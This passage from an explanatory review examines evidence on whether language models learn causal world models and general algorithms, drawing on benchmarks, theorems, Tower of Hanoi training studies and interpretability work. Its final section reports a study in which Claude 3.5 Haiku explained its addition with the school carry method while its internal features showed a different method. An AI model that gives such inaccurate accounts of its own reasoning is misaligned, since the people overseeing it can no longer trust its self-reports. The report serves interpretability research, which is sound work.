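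The results for individual question types fit this explanation badly. The wording alone determines the answer to the collider bias questions. If the question asks whether one variable affects the other, the answer is always no. This is the easiest shortcut in the set, yet GPT-5.6 Sol missed 30% of these questions. In the deterministic counterfactuals, where fixed rules link causes to effects, surface features did not help the random forest, but both reasoning models got over 93% right. GPT-5.5 also did far better on them with reasoning than without, although a memorised shortcut should not need a long chain of thought.

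Clarke and colleagues also deleted information from the questions. Removing the graph and the background conditions lowered five leading models' accuracy by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. This shows that most questions don't need the graph, though the models may still use it when they have it. When the researchers removed the probabilities needed to calculate the answer, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Some of that probably came from guessing based on what usually causes what in such stories, as a causal parrot would. In another test, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" changed GPT-5.2's answers to one question from always right to almost always wrong, which suggests that the model wasn't using a stable method.

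The last piece of evidence is CounterBench, a separate set of counterfactual questions with abstract variable names. Every commercial model scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, where guessing would give 50%, while the random forest trained on CLadder scored 79.1%. GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning did equally badly, which is odd given how much they differ on CLadder. The commercial models all received a "one-word prompt", and a problem with the prompt or the scoring could produce similar scores near 50% for all of them. Someone should repeat the test with room for full answers before drawing conclusions from it.

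### What a capable agent must know

In two theorems, researchers at Google DeepMind derive what an agent must know from what it can do.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that observes part of its environment and makes a decision, such as a doctor who sorts patients by risk. The agent's reward depends on the environment, which its decision doesn't change. Someone then intervenes, for example by giving every patient on the ward a drug, and the agent knows what the intervention was. Suppose the agent makes the best decision after every intervention that resets or shifts a variable, and after every random mixture of such interventions. Then its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct the causal graph, with its probabilities, for everything that affects the reward.

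The theorem assumes that the best decision depends on the state of the environment, since otherwise the agent could succeed without any information about it. The only exceptions to the theorem are very finely tuned environments. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best, the reconstruction is slightly inaccurate and may miss weak causal links.

The proof relies on the points at which the agent changes its bet. Suppose an agent bets at even odds on whether an event will happen, and the event's natural probability is *q*. With probability *m* nobody interferes, and otherwise someone makes the event happen. The event's overall probability is then *mq* + (1 − *m*), and a perfect agent changes its bet when this equals one half. If the change comes at *m* = 0.8, then *q* must be 0.375. Enough of these switching points determine the whole causal model.

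This theorem does not cover the Tower of Hanoi, because the player's moves change the environment. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result that does cover it. They assume an environment with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, at least two possible actions, and rules that stay the same. The agent sees the whole state and always acts the same way in the same situation. Each goal is a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For each goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

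Let *P* be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. From the agent's choices alone, one can estimate *P* with an error of at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The method estimates probabilities by giving an agent a choice between two goals and recording which one it pursues, because a competent agent pursues the one it is more likely to achieve. If the agent handles sequences of 101 sub-goals at 90% of the best possible success rate, the estimate of a 50% probability is off by at most 0.075.

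Each move in the Tower of Hanoi has only one possible result, so *P* is always 0 or 1 and the error is zero for any *n* above 1. Without chance, however, an agent that always acts the same way reaches a given goal either every time or never, so to meet the theorem's condition it must reach every achievable goal in the required set. The models that Su and colleagues connected to a simulator went round in loops even with just one goal, so the theorem can't be used to infer what they had learned about the puzzle.

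The paper also shows that if an agent cares only about the next step, its choices reveal nothing useful about the probabilities, even if the agent is perfect. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main theorem to agents that see only part of their environment.

These theorems show that an agent that can handle every goal or intervention of the required kinds must have information about what its actions do or what causes what. They don't show that any language model can handle all of those goals or interventions. They also concern the information in the agent's behaviour, not the computation behind it, so a lookup table with the right move for every goal would satisfy the 2025 theorem as well as a planner would.

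### Orbits without the law of gravity

A model trained only to predict may capture little of the causal structure behind its data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this with simulated planets. They used Newton's laws to generate orbits in many solar systems and recorded the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals. A transformer trained on sequences of 1,000 observations predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems absent from its training data.

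Kepler could also predict orbits, by treating them as ellipses. Newton's theory explained why orbits have that shape and applied to other problems too. To find out whether the transformer was more like Kepler's method or Newton's theory, Vafa and colleagues trained it further on a small set of examples that gave the gravitational force on a planet at each point of its orbit. It predicted the forces poorly. The researchers then searched for formulas that fit its predictions. These looked nothing like Newton's law, in which the force falls with the square of the distance, and they changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

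The researchers call their general method an inductive bias probe. It tests how a model generalizes from a few examples. An experimenter could apply it to the Tower of Hanoi, where moving disk 1 to B and then to C leaves the same board as moving it straight to C. The experimenter would assign each board a random label, 0 or 1, train the model on a few labelled lists of moves, and look at how it labels other lists. Over many rounds with new random labels, a model that keeps track of the board should tend to give matching labels to lists that lead to the same board, and should often give different labels when the boards differ. The probe has to measure both tendencies, because a model that always answers 0 would score perfectly on the first.

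For orbits, the probe compares the transformer with an ideal learner that knows the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities. The transformer's guesses followed these quantities only weakly. Models trained on the board game Othello also did badly, tending to treat two boards as the same if the same moves were legal on both. In the Tower of Hanoi, a model like that would confuse a board with disks 1 and 2 on A and disk 3 on B with one that has disks 1 and 3 on A and disk 2 on B. The same peg-to-peg moves are legal on both boards, but reaching the goal takes a different sequence of moves from each.

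The orbit study is strong evidence that accurate prediction doesn't require a general law. It is weaker evidence about what transformers can learn, because the training never rewarded learning the force. The simulation left out the planets' pull on each other, so continuing an ellipse was enough to predict each orbit accurately. The transformer was also trained only on coordinates, while a language model is trained on text that includes physics textbooks. The result still matters in practice, because models that did better on the probe also learned new tasks in the same domain better.

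### Finding the rules by acting

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, lets the model experiment, unlike the tests above. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes it as the first major change of format since the original coloured-grid puzzles, intended to test exploration, planning and memory. It has 135 handmade games, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the actions do and what the goal is. The Tower of Hanoi would be a game of this kind if the player saw only coloured bars and a few unlabelled buttons.

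In one game, cd82, one action rotates a container and another dips it in paint. The player has to work out that the aim is to reproduce the pattern in the top left corner by turning the container the right way before dipping it. Later levels of a game often add to the rules, so players have to carry over what they learned and revise it. At least two people without special training have solved each game.

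The score depends on how many actions the player takes. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines it for each level as

(human actions / model's actions)²,

with an upper limit of 115%. The human figure is the "upper-median" count, roughly a middling result among the people who played. A model that takes 100 actions where the human baseline is 10 scores 1%, and one that takes twice as many as the baseline scores 25%. Exploring counts towards the total, so trying every button at random is expensive. Thinking is free, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, because only actions in the game count.

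GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize examined 160 replays and the models' written reasoning to explain the low scores. Coding agents reviewed the logs first, and a person checked their findings. The most common failure was to identify what an action did without working out how it served the goal. By step 6 of cd82, Opus had identified both the rotation and the dipping, but it never combined them into a plan, and it scored zero.

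Both models also mistook new games for familiar ones. In a game about mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect but then kept considering other explanations, including Tetris, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. The errors on altered riddles are similar, but here the model had to notice the resemblance to a familiar game itself, and it could have tested that resemblance with a single action.

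A model could win a level without understanding it. In the game ka59, Opus finished the first level in 37 actions while working from the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to push shapes into place, but Opus kept clicking. A score for the first level alone would not have revealed the mistake. The evidence about GPT-5.5's reasoning is less direct, because the model did not return it in the normal test and ARC Prize used a separate mode that prompted the model to describe its ideas.

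Scores then rose quickly. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% after a later revision of the results. In July 2026, ARC Prize's page *Claude Opus 5* reported 30.16% for that model. In September, its page *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7%. A player who finished every level would score about 0.5% if they took 14 times as many actions as the human baseline, and about 63% if they took 26% more. The failures of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 are therefore a poor guide to what the newest models do.

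On the same day, GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% with a different harness. A harness is the software that passes the game's screen to the model and the model's actions to the game, and it can affect how much of the earlier play the model still has available. The 62.7% came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and which ARC Prize uses to compare them. The 99.9% came from its Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the text it has available as it works.

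The difference matters because a player who forgets an early experiment has to repeat it or guess. If better record-keeping accounts for the gap, GPT-6 Astra could already infer most of the rules but was losing track of them in the standard test, much as models lose track of disks in a long list of moves. But the comparison changes all the features at once, so it can't show which of them helped or by how much. Researchers could find out by switching the features off one at a time and checking whether the model forgets rules it had found or never finds them.

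The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% is still the best evidence in this section that a model can discover unfamiliar rules, since remembered causal statements are of little use in a game that nobody has described. But developers may have trained the models on many similar games, so the rise does not show how efficiently the models learned to do this, which is what matters under Chollet's definition of intelligence.

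## What transformers can compute and what they learn in controlled training

Researchers who train their own models choose every training example, so they can check whether a model succeeds only on cases close to those examples. Their results are easier to interpret with some theory about what a transformer could compute if training found the right weights.

### A fixed number of layers

To produce one token, a transformer passes the text through a fixed number of layers. Each layer computes new numbers for every token, using what the layer below computed for that token and the earlier ones. If every step of a calculation needs the result of the step before, a long calculation can need more layers than the model has. A longer prompt gives each layer more tokens to process in parallel but doesn't add layers. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares a single pass through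 the layers to a circuit that gets wider as the input grows but never deeper.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what transformers can compute. Under common assumptions about numerical precision, a transformer that answers without a chain of thought can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits can solve in a fixed number of sequential steps, however long the input is. The number of gates in the circuit can grow with the input, but no faster than some power of its length. Each gate can read any number of earlier results and compute AND, OR, NOT or whether most of its inputs are 1.

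TC⁰ includes counting, adding and multiplying numbers of any length. It probably doesn't include tracking five cups through a long list of rearrangements. One person can follow the instructions one at a time. Several people working in parallel can combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, but the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list. He and colleagues use a version of this task with 60 possible arrangements, and state that on long lists a single pass can do no better than guess.

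That claim must depend on an unproved assumption. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that TC⁰ might equal P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by some power of the input length. The cup problem is in P, so if the two classes were equal, which few computer scientists expect, a fixed number of layers would be enough to solve it.

A chain of thought gets around the limit because each token the model writes becomes input to the next pass. In the cup problem, the model can write down the arrangement after every instruction, and each update is easy. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, show how the benefit depends on the number of written steps. If that number grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the model gains little. If it grows in proportion to the input length, the model can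 simulate any finite automaton, including one that tracks the cups. If it can grow as any fixed power of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P.

The proof describes a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer writes one token per step and doesn't store the tape anywhere. It retrieves the symbol on a square by attending to the token that records what the machine wrote on its last visit there. A model that lists Hanoi moves could similarly find disk 3 by attending to the last move that mentions it. But Merrill and Sabharwal construct this transformer by hand, with an idealised form of attention, and the proof doesn't show that training would produce it.

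### What one pass could do with the Tower of Hanoi

Goal recursion looks like the kind of calculation that needs many steps in order, but a little algebra shows that it isn't. Number the pegs 0, 1 and 2, and suppose the tower must end up on peg *g*. The largest disk's target is *g*. If a disk is already on its target, the next smaller disk has the same target. Otherwise the next smaller disk has to get out of the way, so its target is the third peg. If disk *k* is on peg *p*ₖ and its target is *t*ₖ, both cases give

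*t*ₖ₋₁ = −(*p*ₖ + *t*ₖ), counting in threes so that 3 is 0 and −1 is 2.

The best move puts the smallest disk that is not on its target peg onto that peg. At the start of the three-disk puzzle, every disk is on peg 0 and *g* is 2. The targets are 2 for disk 3, then −(0 + 2) = 1 for disk 2, then −(0 + 1) = 2 for disk 1. Disk 1 therefore moves to peg 2, which is the first move (A → C) in the table of seven moves.

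Substituting each formula into the next removes the need to go in order. For three disks,

*t*₁ = *g* + *p*₃ − *p*₂,

and with more disks the sum just gets longer, with alternating signs. Adding up a list and taking the remainder after dividing by 3 is a form of counting, so fixed-depth circuits can compute all the targets at once. In principle, a single pass could find the best next move from any position to a tower on any peg, for any number of disks. The nested goals that strain human memory need not be a chain of dependent steps for a transformer.

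Listing the solution still requires written steps because every move takes at least one token. The list also grows faster than any fixed power of the number of disks, so with enough disks it outgrows even the longest chain of thought in Merrill and Sabharwal's results. Some less regular puzzles probably need written steps even when the answer is only yes or no. For example, a prompt might list positions with arbitrary one-way moves between them and ask whether the goal can be reached. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a single pass probably can't solve this, but that a number of written steps that grows with the square of the input length is enough.

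TC⁰ limits therefore don't explain the collapse at about eight disks in the Apple study. The reasoning models could write thousands of tokens, finding the best next move is within TC⁰, and the limits concern inputs of unbounded length. Eight disks have only 6,561 possible positions, so a modest lookup table could store the best move for each.

### Erasing the chain of thought

He and colleagues tested the theory on the cup problem. They trained small transformers, most with four layers, on lists of 8 to 128 rearrangements. Models that wrote the arrangement after each one were right at every length. When the researchers erased these intermediate arrangements and asked for the answer, accuracy fell to chance. Models that had learned to answer at once could follow only short lists, though those with more layers could follow longer ones.

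The researchers then erased the chains of thought of open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on two sets of maths problems, and accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences did not reduce accuracy, but shuffling the tokens reduced it as much as erasing the whole chain. When they kept only the beginning of a chain, accuracy depended on how often that part already contained the answer.

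This is good evidence that the models find their answers while writing, since they could not produce them without the text. It is weaker evidence that the maths problems cannot be solved in one pass. Reasoning models have little training in answering immediately, so some of the drop in performance may come from the unfamiliar format. The result also doesn't show that the written steps mean what they appear to mean, because the theorem also applies to a chain of thought that no person could read.

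*Beyond Semantics*, a 2025 paper by Kaya Stechly, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues, tested whether the steps a model writes before its answer must be meaningful to help. The researchers trained transformers to find paths through mazes. Each example contained a maze, a record of how a standard search algorithm had explored it, and the path. Models trained on these records found more paths than models trained on paths alone, but they sometimes wrote an invalid record followed by a correct path. The researchers then replaced each record with one from a different maze. Models trained on the mismatched records did about as well as those trained on the correct ones, and did better on some unfamiliar kinds of maze.

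So a model that improves after training on search records hasn't necessarily learned to search. The two studies are still compatible. A maze path takes many tokens, so a model with a useless record still makes many passes while it writes the path, whereas He and colleagues asked for an answer immediately after the erased text. The mazes were also limited in size, and in theory a single pass can do a lot on small problems.

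### Which procedures carry over to longer problems

A transformer that could represent an algorithm may learn something else that fits the training examples equally well. Researchers often test for this by training on short problems and testing on longer ones. Success on the longer problems is called length generalisation.

In *What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?* (2023), Hattie Zhou and colleagues defined a small programming language whose basic operations are easy for a transformer, such as finding an earlier token that matches a given one. They conjectured that transformers tend to generalise to longer inputs when a short program in this language solves the task at every length. For example, a program can copy a string with no repeated letters by looking up the letter it just wrote in the original string and writing the one that follows. Transformers trained on this task generalised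 to longer strings. When letters can repeat, the program may find the wrong occurrence of a letter, and the models generalised poorly.

The format of a problem also matters. Models extended addition to longer numbers more easily when researchers labelled the digits so that the models could match them up. For the Tower of Hanoi, the proposal seems to favour Olive's rule, with the position written out after each move, over the binary method, which needs arithmetic on the move number that the language largely leaves out. The proposal is a conjecture supported by results on a set of tasks. It is easier to confirm than to refute, because failing to find a short program doesn't show that none exists.

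Multiplication is a well-known example of a task that transformers can represent but often fail to learn. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues drew each multiplication as a graph of small steps, such as multiplying two digits or adding a carry. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on a very large set of multiplication problems. The model did well on new problems of the same sizes but badly on longer numbers. It was more likely to answer correctly when parts of a problem's graph had appeared in training, so the researchers concluded that the models match pieces of computations they have seen instead of learning the general procedure.

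Some pieces are enough to get part of an answer right. For example, the last digit of 47 × 36 is 2 because 7 × 6 = 42, whatever the other digits are. But a model that had learned the procedure would produce the same result if it carried out familiar steps more reliably than rare ones. The failure on longer numbers is better evidence against a general procedure, at least in these models, which predate reasoning models.

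Later work shows that what a model learns depends heavily on its architecture and training text. In *To Infinity and Beyond*, Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025) trained small models to imitate every step of a procedure. The models could use a memory tool that moves a pointer along the text and returns the token it finds. Some were transformers, while others, such as Mamba, compress everything they have read into a fixed-size memory. The table shows the largest problem on which each model scored above 5%, and its accuracy on that problem. The multiplication problems used a single-digit multiplier.

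| | Multiplication, trained on up to 10 digits | Tower of Hanoi, trained on up to 8 disks |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 1,000 digits (100%) | 12 disks (49%) |
| LSTM (an older design with fixed memory) | 500 digits (100%) | 8 disks (100%) |
| Pythia (transformer) | 20 digits (79%) | 8 disks (100%) |
| Mistral (transformer that attends only to recent text) | 13 digits (25%) | 8 disks (100%) |

Mamba's multiplication is an impressive case of length generalisation, although its training text included the procedure. The transformers had the same demonstrations and tool, but generalised little beyond their training lengths.

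### Models trained on the Tower of Hanoi

The Hanoi column shows that a perfect score can be misleading. The transformers always solved eight-disk towers, which take 255 moves, but almost never solved anything larger. Occasional slips accounted for some of the earlier failures on long lists, but they can't explain this result. With a constant error rate, a model that solves eight disks 99% of the time should solve nine about 98% of the time. Unfamiliar disk numbers are not the cause either, because Malach and colleagues gave the disks random sizes from 1 to 100 at every tower height. The models had learned to solve towers of the heights they had practised on.

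Mamba's 49% at twelve disks means that it often completed 4,095 moves, 16 times the longest solution in its training, which takes more than recalling a stored list. But the result comes from the best of ten training runs that differed only in their random starting point, so a typical run did worse. The same design and data apparently produce a model that extends the procedure only in some runs.

Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026) had much poorer results in *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*. They trained two small transformers, T5 and GPT-2, to predict the next position from the current position and the goal. The best version solved one of nine held-out Hanoi puzzles, and that one had a single disk. In Blocksworld, a version of T5 pretrained on ordinary text solved 97% of new puzzles with up to seven blocks and 81% of those with eight to ten.

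Mannem and colleagues attribute the poor Hanoi results to the exponential length of the solutions and suggest that a direct mapping from one position to the next can't represent the recursion. Neither explanation works for two-disk puzzles, which take three moves. The formula for the targets also shows that the best next move depends on the current position in a simple way. A shortage of data is a more likely cause, since there were only 42 Hanoi puzzles with up to seven disks, six of each size, compared with 549 in Blocksworld. The comparison of larger puzzles is also uneven, because the Blocksworld solutions averaged about nine moves while a ten-disk Hanoi puzzle takes 1,023.

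In July 2026, a small transformer solved every tower from 1 to 20 disks. Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026), in *Planning with Transformers*, trained it to expand one instruction at a time. Given an instruction to transfer five disks from A to C, it writes three new ones:

> transfer 4 disks from A to B
> move disk 5 from A to C
> transfer 4 disks from B to C

Ordinary software keeps the unfinished instructions in a stack and passes only the top one to the model, so the model never has to track a nested goal or process a long text. Earlier sections identified both as burdens for large models.

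The researchers held back 15% of the instructions from training, so the model had to handle some it had never seen. But the training covered every size up to 20 disks, and there are few instructions to learn. With 20 disk numbers and six ways to choose a starting peg and a target, there are 120 possible transfers and 120 possible moves. A solution with over a million moves repeats these same 240 instructions. The model learned a template with a number that goes down by one, and the researchers supplied the recursion. The experiment doesn't show what the model would do with 21 disks.

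An earlier version of the system suggests what might go wrong. In that version, the model also had to calculate where in memory to find the next instruction. It solved 92% of towers of up to 15 disks when 5% of the training examples were held back, but only 41% when half were. Most failures involved arithmetic with numbers the model had not seen, and the failures disappeared when ordinary software did the arithmetic.

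The fourth study, *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026), used a simulated robot arm to compare π0, a neural network that turns camera images and instructions into arm movements, with a hybrid system. The hybrid uses a classical planner to choose the moves and neural networks to carry them out. With three blocks in place of disks, the hybrid succeeded 95% of the time, while the better of two versions of π0 succeeded 34% of the time. With four blocks, which neither system had seen solved in training, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and both versions of π0 failed.

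Both versions of π0 failed with four blocks, including the one that received a correct plan from outside, one instruction at a time. That version's failure must lie in carrying out the plan, for instance in gripping or placing the blocks. The version without a plan may have had the same trouble, so its failure is weak evidence that it had memorised the three-block solution instead of learning the rules. The hybrid's success with four blocks is mostly due to its planner, which searches for a new solution whenever the problem changes. The hybrid's training data included no complete Hanoi solution, although people had labelled the steps from which it learned the rules.

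### Hard boards solved, easy boards failed

A model can also fail on problems easier than those it trained on. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small transformer on the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. The training text was a million random boards, each followed by the moves a "teacher" program used to solve it step by step.

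The model then solved 99.9% of new random boards. It can't have memorised them, because there are more than ten trillion possible boards. Yet it failed on a board one move from the solution. Given a solved board, it made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that could not move. It assigned its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

Bhatia explains that only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million training examples would probably not include any that start with such an easy board. But every solution in the training text passes through these positions at the end, so the model had made the last move correctly many thousands of times after a long game. It failed only when the same position came at the beginning. A program that used only the current board would treat both cases the same way. The model seems to have learned what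 the teacher does at each stage of a game, so its moves depend partly on what came before.

Futuhi and Sturtevant also trained a model to sort a stack of pancakes by flipping the top part of it, and found a milder case of the same error. With eight pancakes, the model solved all 40,320 possible arrangements except the stack that was already sorted. It had never seen a sorted stack as a starting point, and it flipped the smallest pancake twice, which did no harm, before it stopped.

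Bhatia's essay, published on a personal website, describes a single model, and more varied training would presumably remove the error. The experiment still shows that 3,000 random tests can miss a serious gap in a procedure, because they come from the same range as the training examples. Tests on random Hanoi positions have the same weakness, so a careful test would also include solved towers and towers one move from the goal.

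### From small models to large ones

In August 2025, Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues at Arizona State University argued from experiments on small models that chain-of-thought reasoning may be a "mirage". They trained transformers to apply two operations to short strings of letters, replacing each letter with one further along the alphabet and rotating the order of the letters. The training examples showed some combinations of these operations with the intermediate steps written out. The models handled those combinations almost perfectly but failed on new ones and on strings of other lengths. Sometimes they wrote plausible steps that did not support the answer. A little further training on the new cases made the models accurate on those too.

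The researchers concluded that a chain of thought reproduces patterns from the training data and breaks down outside them. An obvious objection is that their main models were very small and were trained only on these strings. A network trained on only a few combinations of two operations is unlikely to learn that operations can be combined freely. Ordinary text contains many examples of instructions combined in new ways, and a large model may learn this general rule from them.

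Some of the evidence supports this objection. Mannem and colleagues attribute a gain of 97 percentage points for T5 in Blocksworld to earlier training on ordinary text, so results from models without such training can be a poor guide to models that have it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success on planning problems written in random strings is also hard to reconcile with the idea that models generally fail on unfamiliar text.

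But a larger model doesn't always do better. Futuhi and Sturtevant also trained a small model to carry out a standard search through mazes, and it completed all but one of 450 searches. Qwen3.5-9B, a general-purpose model about 778 times larger, completed none, with or without thinking, even though it had the same instructions and the same external stack. Only the small model had been trained on this task and format, so the comparison is better evidence about the effect of training than about the effect of size.

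Small models are therefore most useful for refuting an inference. Anyone who argues that a model must have a general method because it scores 99.9% on new problems has to explain how that model differs from Bhatia's, and size alone is not an explanation. Small models are much less useful for predicting where a particular large model will fail. Researchers could test whether such gaps close as models grow by training increasingly large models on the same known text and testing each one just outside the range it was trained on. As the orbit study in the previous section suggests, they would also have to vary what the training rewards.

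The theoretical limits apply to transformers of any size, as long as the number of layers is fixed. The proofs don't give the input length at which a particular model would reach these limits. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, relating such results to the behaviour of trained models is a central challenge for the field.

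## Evidence from inside the network

The same answers can come from different methods, even within one network at different points in training. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add numbers. For about 8,000 rounds of training, its scores hardly changed, and it got the training examples right but most new ones wrong. During that time, a general method was gradually replacing the memorised answers inside the network, but a test that used only questions and answers would have missed the change.

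### Probes and interventions

As a transformer processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a fact from these numbers, such as which peg disk 3 is on in the Tower of Hanoi. If the probe also works on puzzle positions it was not trained on, the activations contain that information.

Being able to read the position of disk 3 from a network's activations doesn't show that the network uses that information. A list of Tower of Hanoi moves determines where every disk is, so activations that summarise the list for some other purpose may also reveal the disk's position.

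To find out whether a network uses the information, researchers have to intervene. In activation patching, they run the network on two prompts and copy some of the activations from one run into the other. Suppose disk 3 is on peg A in the first prompt and on peg C in the second. Researchers copy the activations that seem to record disk 3's position from the second run into the first. If the network then chooses the move that would be right with disk 3 on peg C, those activations affect its choice in the expected way.

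A drop in accuracy is weaker evidence than a specific, predicted change in the answer, because almost any large disturbance can make a network less accurate. Researchers therefore compare an intervention with a control, such as a random change of the same size.

### Addition by rotation

Nanda and colleagues' network learned addition modulo 113, in which counting returns to 0 after 112. Its method is easier to follow modulo 7, where 5 + 4 = 2. If the numbers 0 to 6 are spaced equally around a circle, each step is a seventh of a turn. Five-sevenths of a turn followed by four-sevenths makes nine-sevenths, which ends at the same point as two-sevenths, so the return to 0 happens automatically. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with a slide rule, which adds lengths along a straight line.

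The network represents each number by the sine and cosine of its angle. It combines them using the formula

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

and the matching formula for the sine, which together give the angle of the sum. It then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The cosine is 1 when the two coincide and smaller otherwise.

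With one circle, the answers next to the right one also score quite well. The network therefore uses several circles, each with a different spacing between the numbers, and adds up the scores. The table shows the scores for 5 + 4 modulo 7 with two circles. On the second circle, each step is two-sevenths of a turn.

| Possible answer | First circle | Second circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
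| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

If the numbers modulo 113 were placed in order around a single circle, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours nearly as much, 0.998. The trained network used five circles, on which consecutive numbers are 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a turn apart. If all five circles had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

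Several interventions support this account. Removing any one of the five circles from the network's output made its predictions much worse, while removing everything except the five circles made them better. Replacing the activity of 433 of the network's 512 neurons with values calculated from simple sine and cosine formulas did not change its accuracy.

The same method explains the 8,000 rounds without visible progress. The network had trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. When the researchers removed the five circles early in training, it still did well on these pairs, so it must have memorised them. Later in training, removing the circles made it do worse and worse on the same pairs, although its scores with the circles intact stayed flat. Accuracy on new pairs rose sharply only when training, which penalised large weights, removed what was left of the memorised answers.

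This is about as clear a case of a learned algorithm as anyone has found, but the network had one layer and one task, and the analysis took a lot of manual work. The findings can also depend on which mathematical tool researchers use. For networks that learn modular multiplication, earlier analyses suggested a messier method because the activations seemed to involve every possible circle. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), this was an artefact of using a tool designed for addition, and a tool suited to multiplication revealed a simple method in which the network turns multiplication into addition.

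Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 6 is 3³ and 4 is 3⁴, their product is 3⁷. The powers repeat every six steps, so 3⁷ equals 3¹, and 6 × 4 = 3. The network can add the exponents on a circle just as it adds ordinary numbers. A network that looks disorderly may therefore be using a simple method that nobody has recognised yet.

### Arithmetic with heuristics

Language models trained on ordinary text seem to do arithmetic less neatly. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models, mainly Llama3-8B, on short prompts such as "226 − 68 =". The models had to answer without a chain of thought.

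The researchers patched in activations from other sums to find the parts of the model that affected its answer. A few attention components copied the two numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt, and blocks of neurons in the later layers then produced the answer. A probe could read the answer accurately only at the last position, from layer 16 onwards. About 200 neurons in each of these later layers, or 1.5% of the total, were enough for most of the model's performance.

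Nikankin and colleagues then plotted each important neuron's activity for every pair of numbers. Many neurons showed simple patterns. One responded to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and slightly raised the probability of answers in that range. Others responded when the first number was even, or when it fell within a certain range. A program matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such heuristic.

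To check that the heuristics mattered, the researchers disabled all the neurons for one heuristic at a time. Accuracy, initially 95%, fell by an average of 29 percentage points on the sums where the heuristic applied, and by less on other sums. The researchers also disabled the neurons for all the heuristics that should apply to a particular sum. This lowered accuracy much more than disabling the same number of neurons from heuristics that did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, disabling 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero.

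Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" because many independent rules each add a little support for the right answer, in no particular order. The model fails when their combined support is too weak. The sums that Llama got wrong had slightly more relevant neurons on average than the ones it got right, so a shortage of rules did not cause the errors.

The interventions are good evidence that these neurons produce the answers, but the evidence that no tidier method connects them is weaker. The researchers chose the categories by eye, and the multiplication example shows that a different mathematical description can reveal order that an earlier one did not. Other researchers had already found that language models use circular patterns for addition. Nikankin and colleagues accept this but consider it only part of the mechanism. The models they studied also treated each number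 up to a limit as a single token, which makes the school method of working digit by digit harder to use.

### Parallel paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar mixture in one of the company's own models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They built a more readable substitute for the model, with 30 million "features" in place of its neurons. Many features respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or a number ending in 9. The researchers traced how features influenced each other on a given prompt, then checked the result by suppressing or activating features in Claude itself.

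When Claude adds 36 and 59, one path estimates that the sum is near 92. A parallel path uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to compute that the sum ends in 5. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is Claude's answer.

The researchers then asked Claude how it got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught in school, but the researchers found no sign of it in the features. Lindsey and colleagues point out that Claude learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, and that its way of doing addition developed separately during training. The example shows that a model can correctly describe one method while using another. But Claude answered in one word here, so the example doesn't show that a model ignores the columns when it writes them out before answering.

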